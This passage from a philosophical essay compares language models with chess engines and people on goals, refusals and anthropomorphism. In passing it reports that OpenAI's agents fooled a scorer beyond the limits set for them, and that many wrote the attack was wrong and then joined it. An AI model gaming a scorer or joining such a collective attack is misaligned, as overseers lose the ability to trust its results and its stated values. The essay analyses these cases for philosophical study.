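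*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy, but whose objectives and limits still depend on how people design and use it. The term avoids implying human motives, but it fits OpenAI's agents only loosely, because nobody had specified the goal of fooling the scorer and the limits people had set didn't stop them.

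### Which objections still apply

A chess engine can't respond to its opponent's chest pains by stopping the game. This is a good objection to comparing the engine with a human player, but a weak one to comparing a human player with a language model that plays chess in a chat window, because the model's opponent can tell it about the pains. A language model can also take up a different goal in the middle of a sentence, which an engine can't do. Some of OpenAI's agents even put their assigned task at risk for the sake of a shared project, somewhat as the robot in Dennett's story might give up its mission.

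The objection that a machine has nothing by which to judge its goal is also weaker for a language model. A chess engine has only its evaluation function, but when a language model refuses to write a threatening letter, a tendency from its training prevails over one from the instruction. This looks a little like a person deciding that something she has been asked to do isn't worth doing. How similar the two are depends on what produces the refusal. Smith and colleagues note that some models seem to reason carefully about what to refuse, while others react to superficial cues in the request.

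Other objections are as strong as before. Currie, in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, argues that ChatGPT lacks emotions, as well as beliefs and desires of the kind that people have. Critics can say the same of an engine, and a language model's wider knowledge doesn't answer the objection, because a system can describe grief in detail without grieving. The enactive objection also stands, because a language model still has nothing at stake.

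Differences in duration also make the comparison harder. The woman's plan to have a family lasts for years and affects where she lives and what she saves. If Goldstein and Lederman are right, the agent in a conversation usually lasts only as long as the conversation. Developers can give a model a memory that spans months, and it might then keep working on a project for that long. But it would still be more like the salesman with his quota than the woman, unless something besides the instruction kept it working.

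A language model's domain is wide enough to include claims about its own goals, whereas people can judge a chess engine only by its moves. These claims are hard to interpret, because the model has learned from countless people who wrote about what they wanted and can produce similar sentences whether or not they are true of it. For example, many of OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack was wrong and then joined it. A person who did this would seem weak-willed or cynical. Something similar might be true of the agents, or what they wrote about right and wrong might have had little influence on what they did next.
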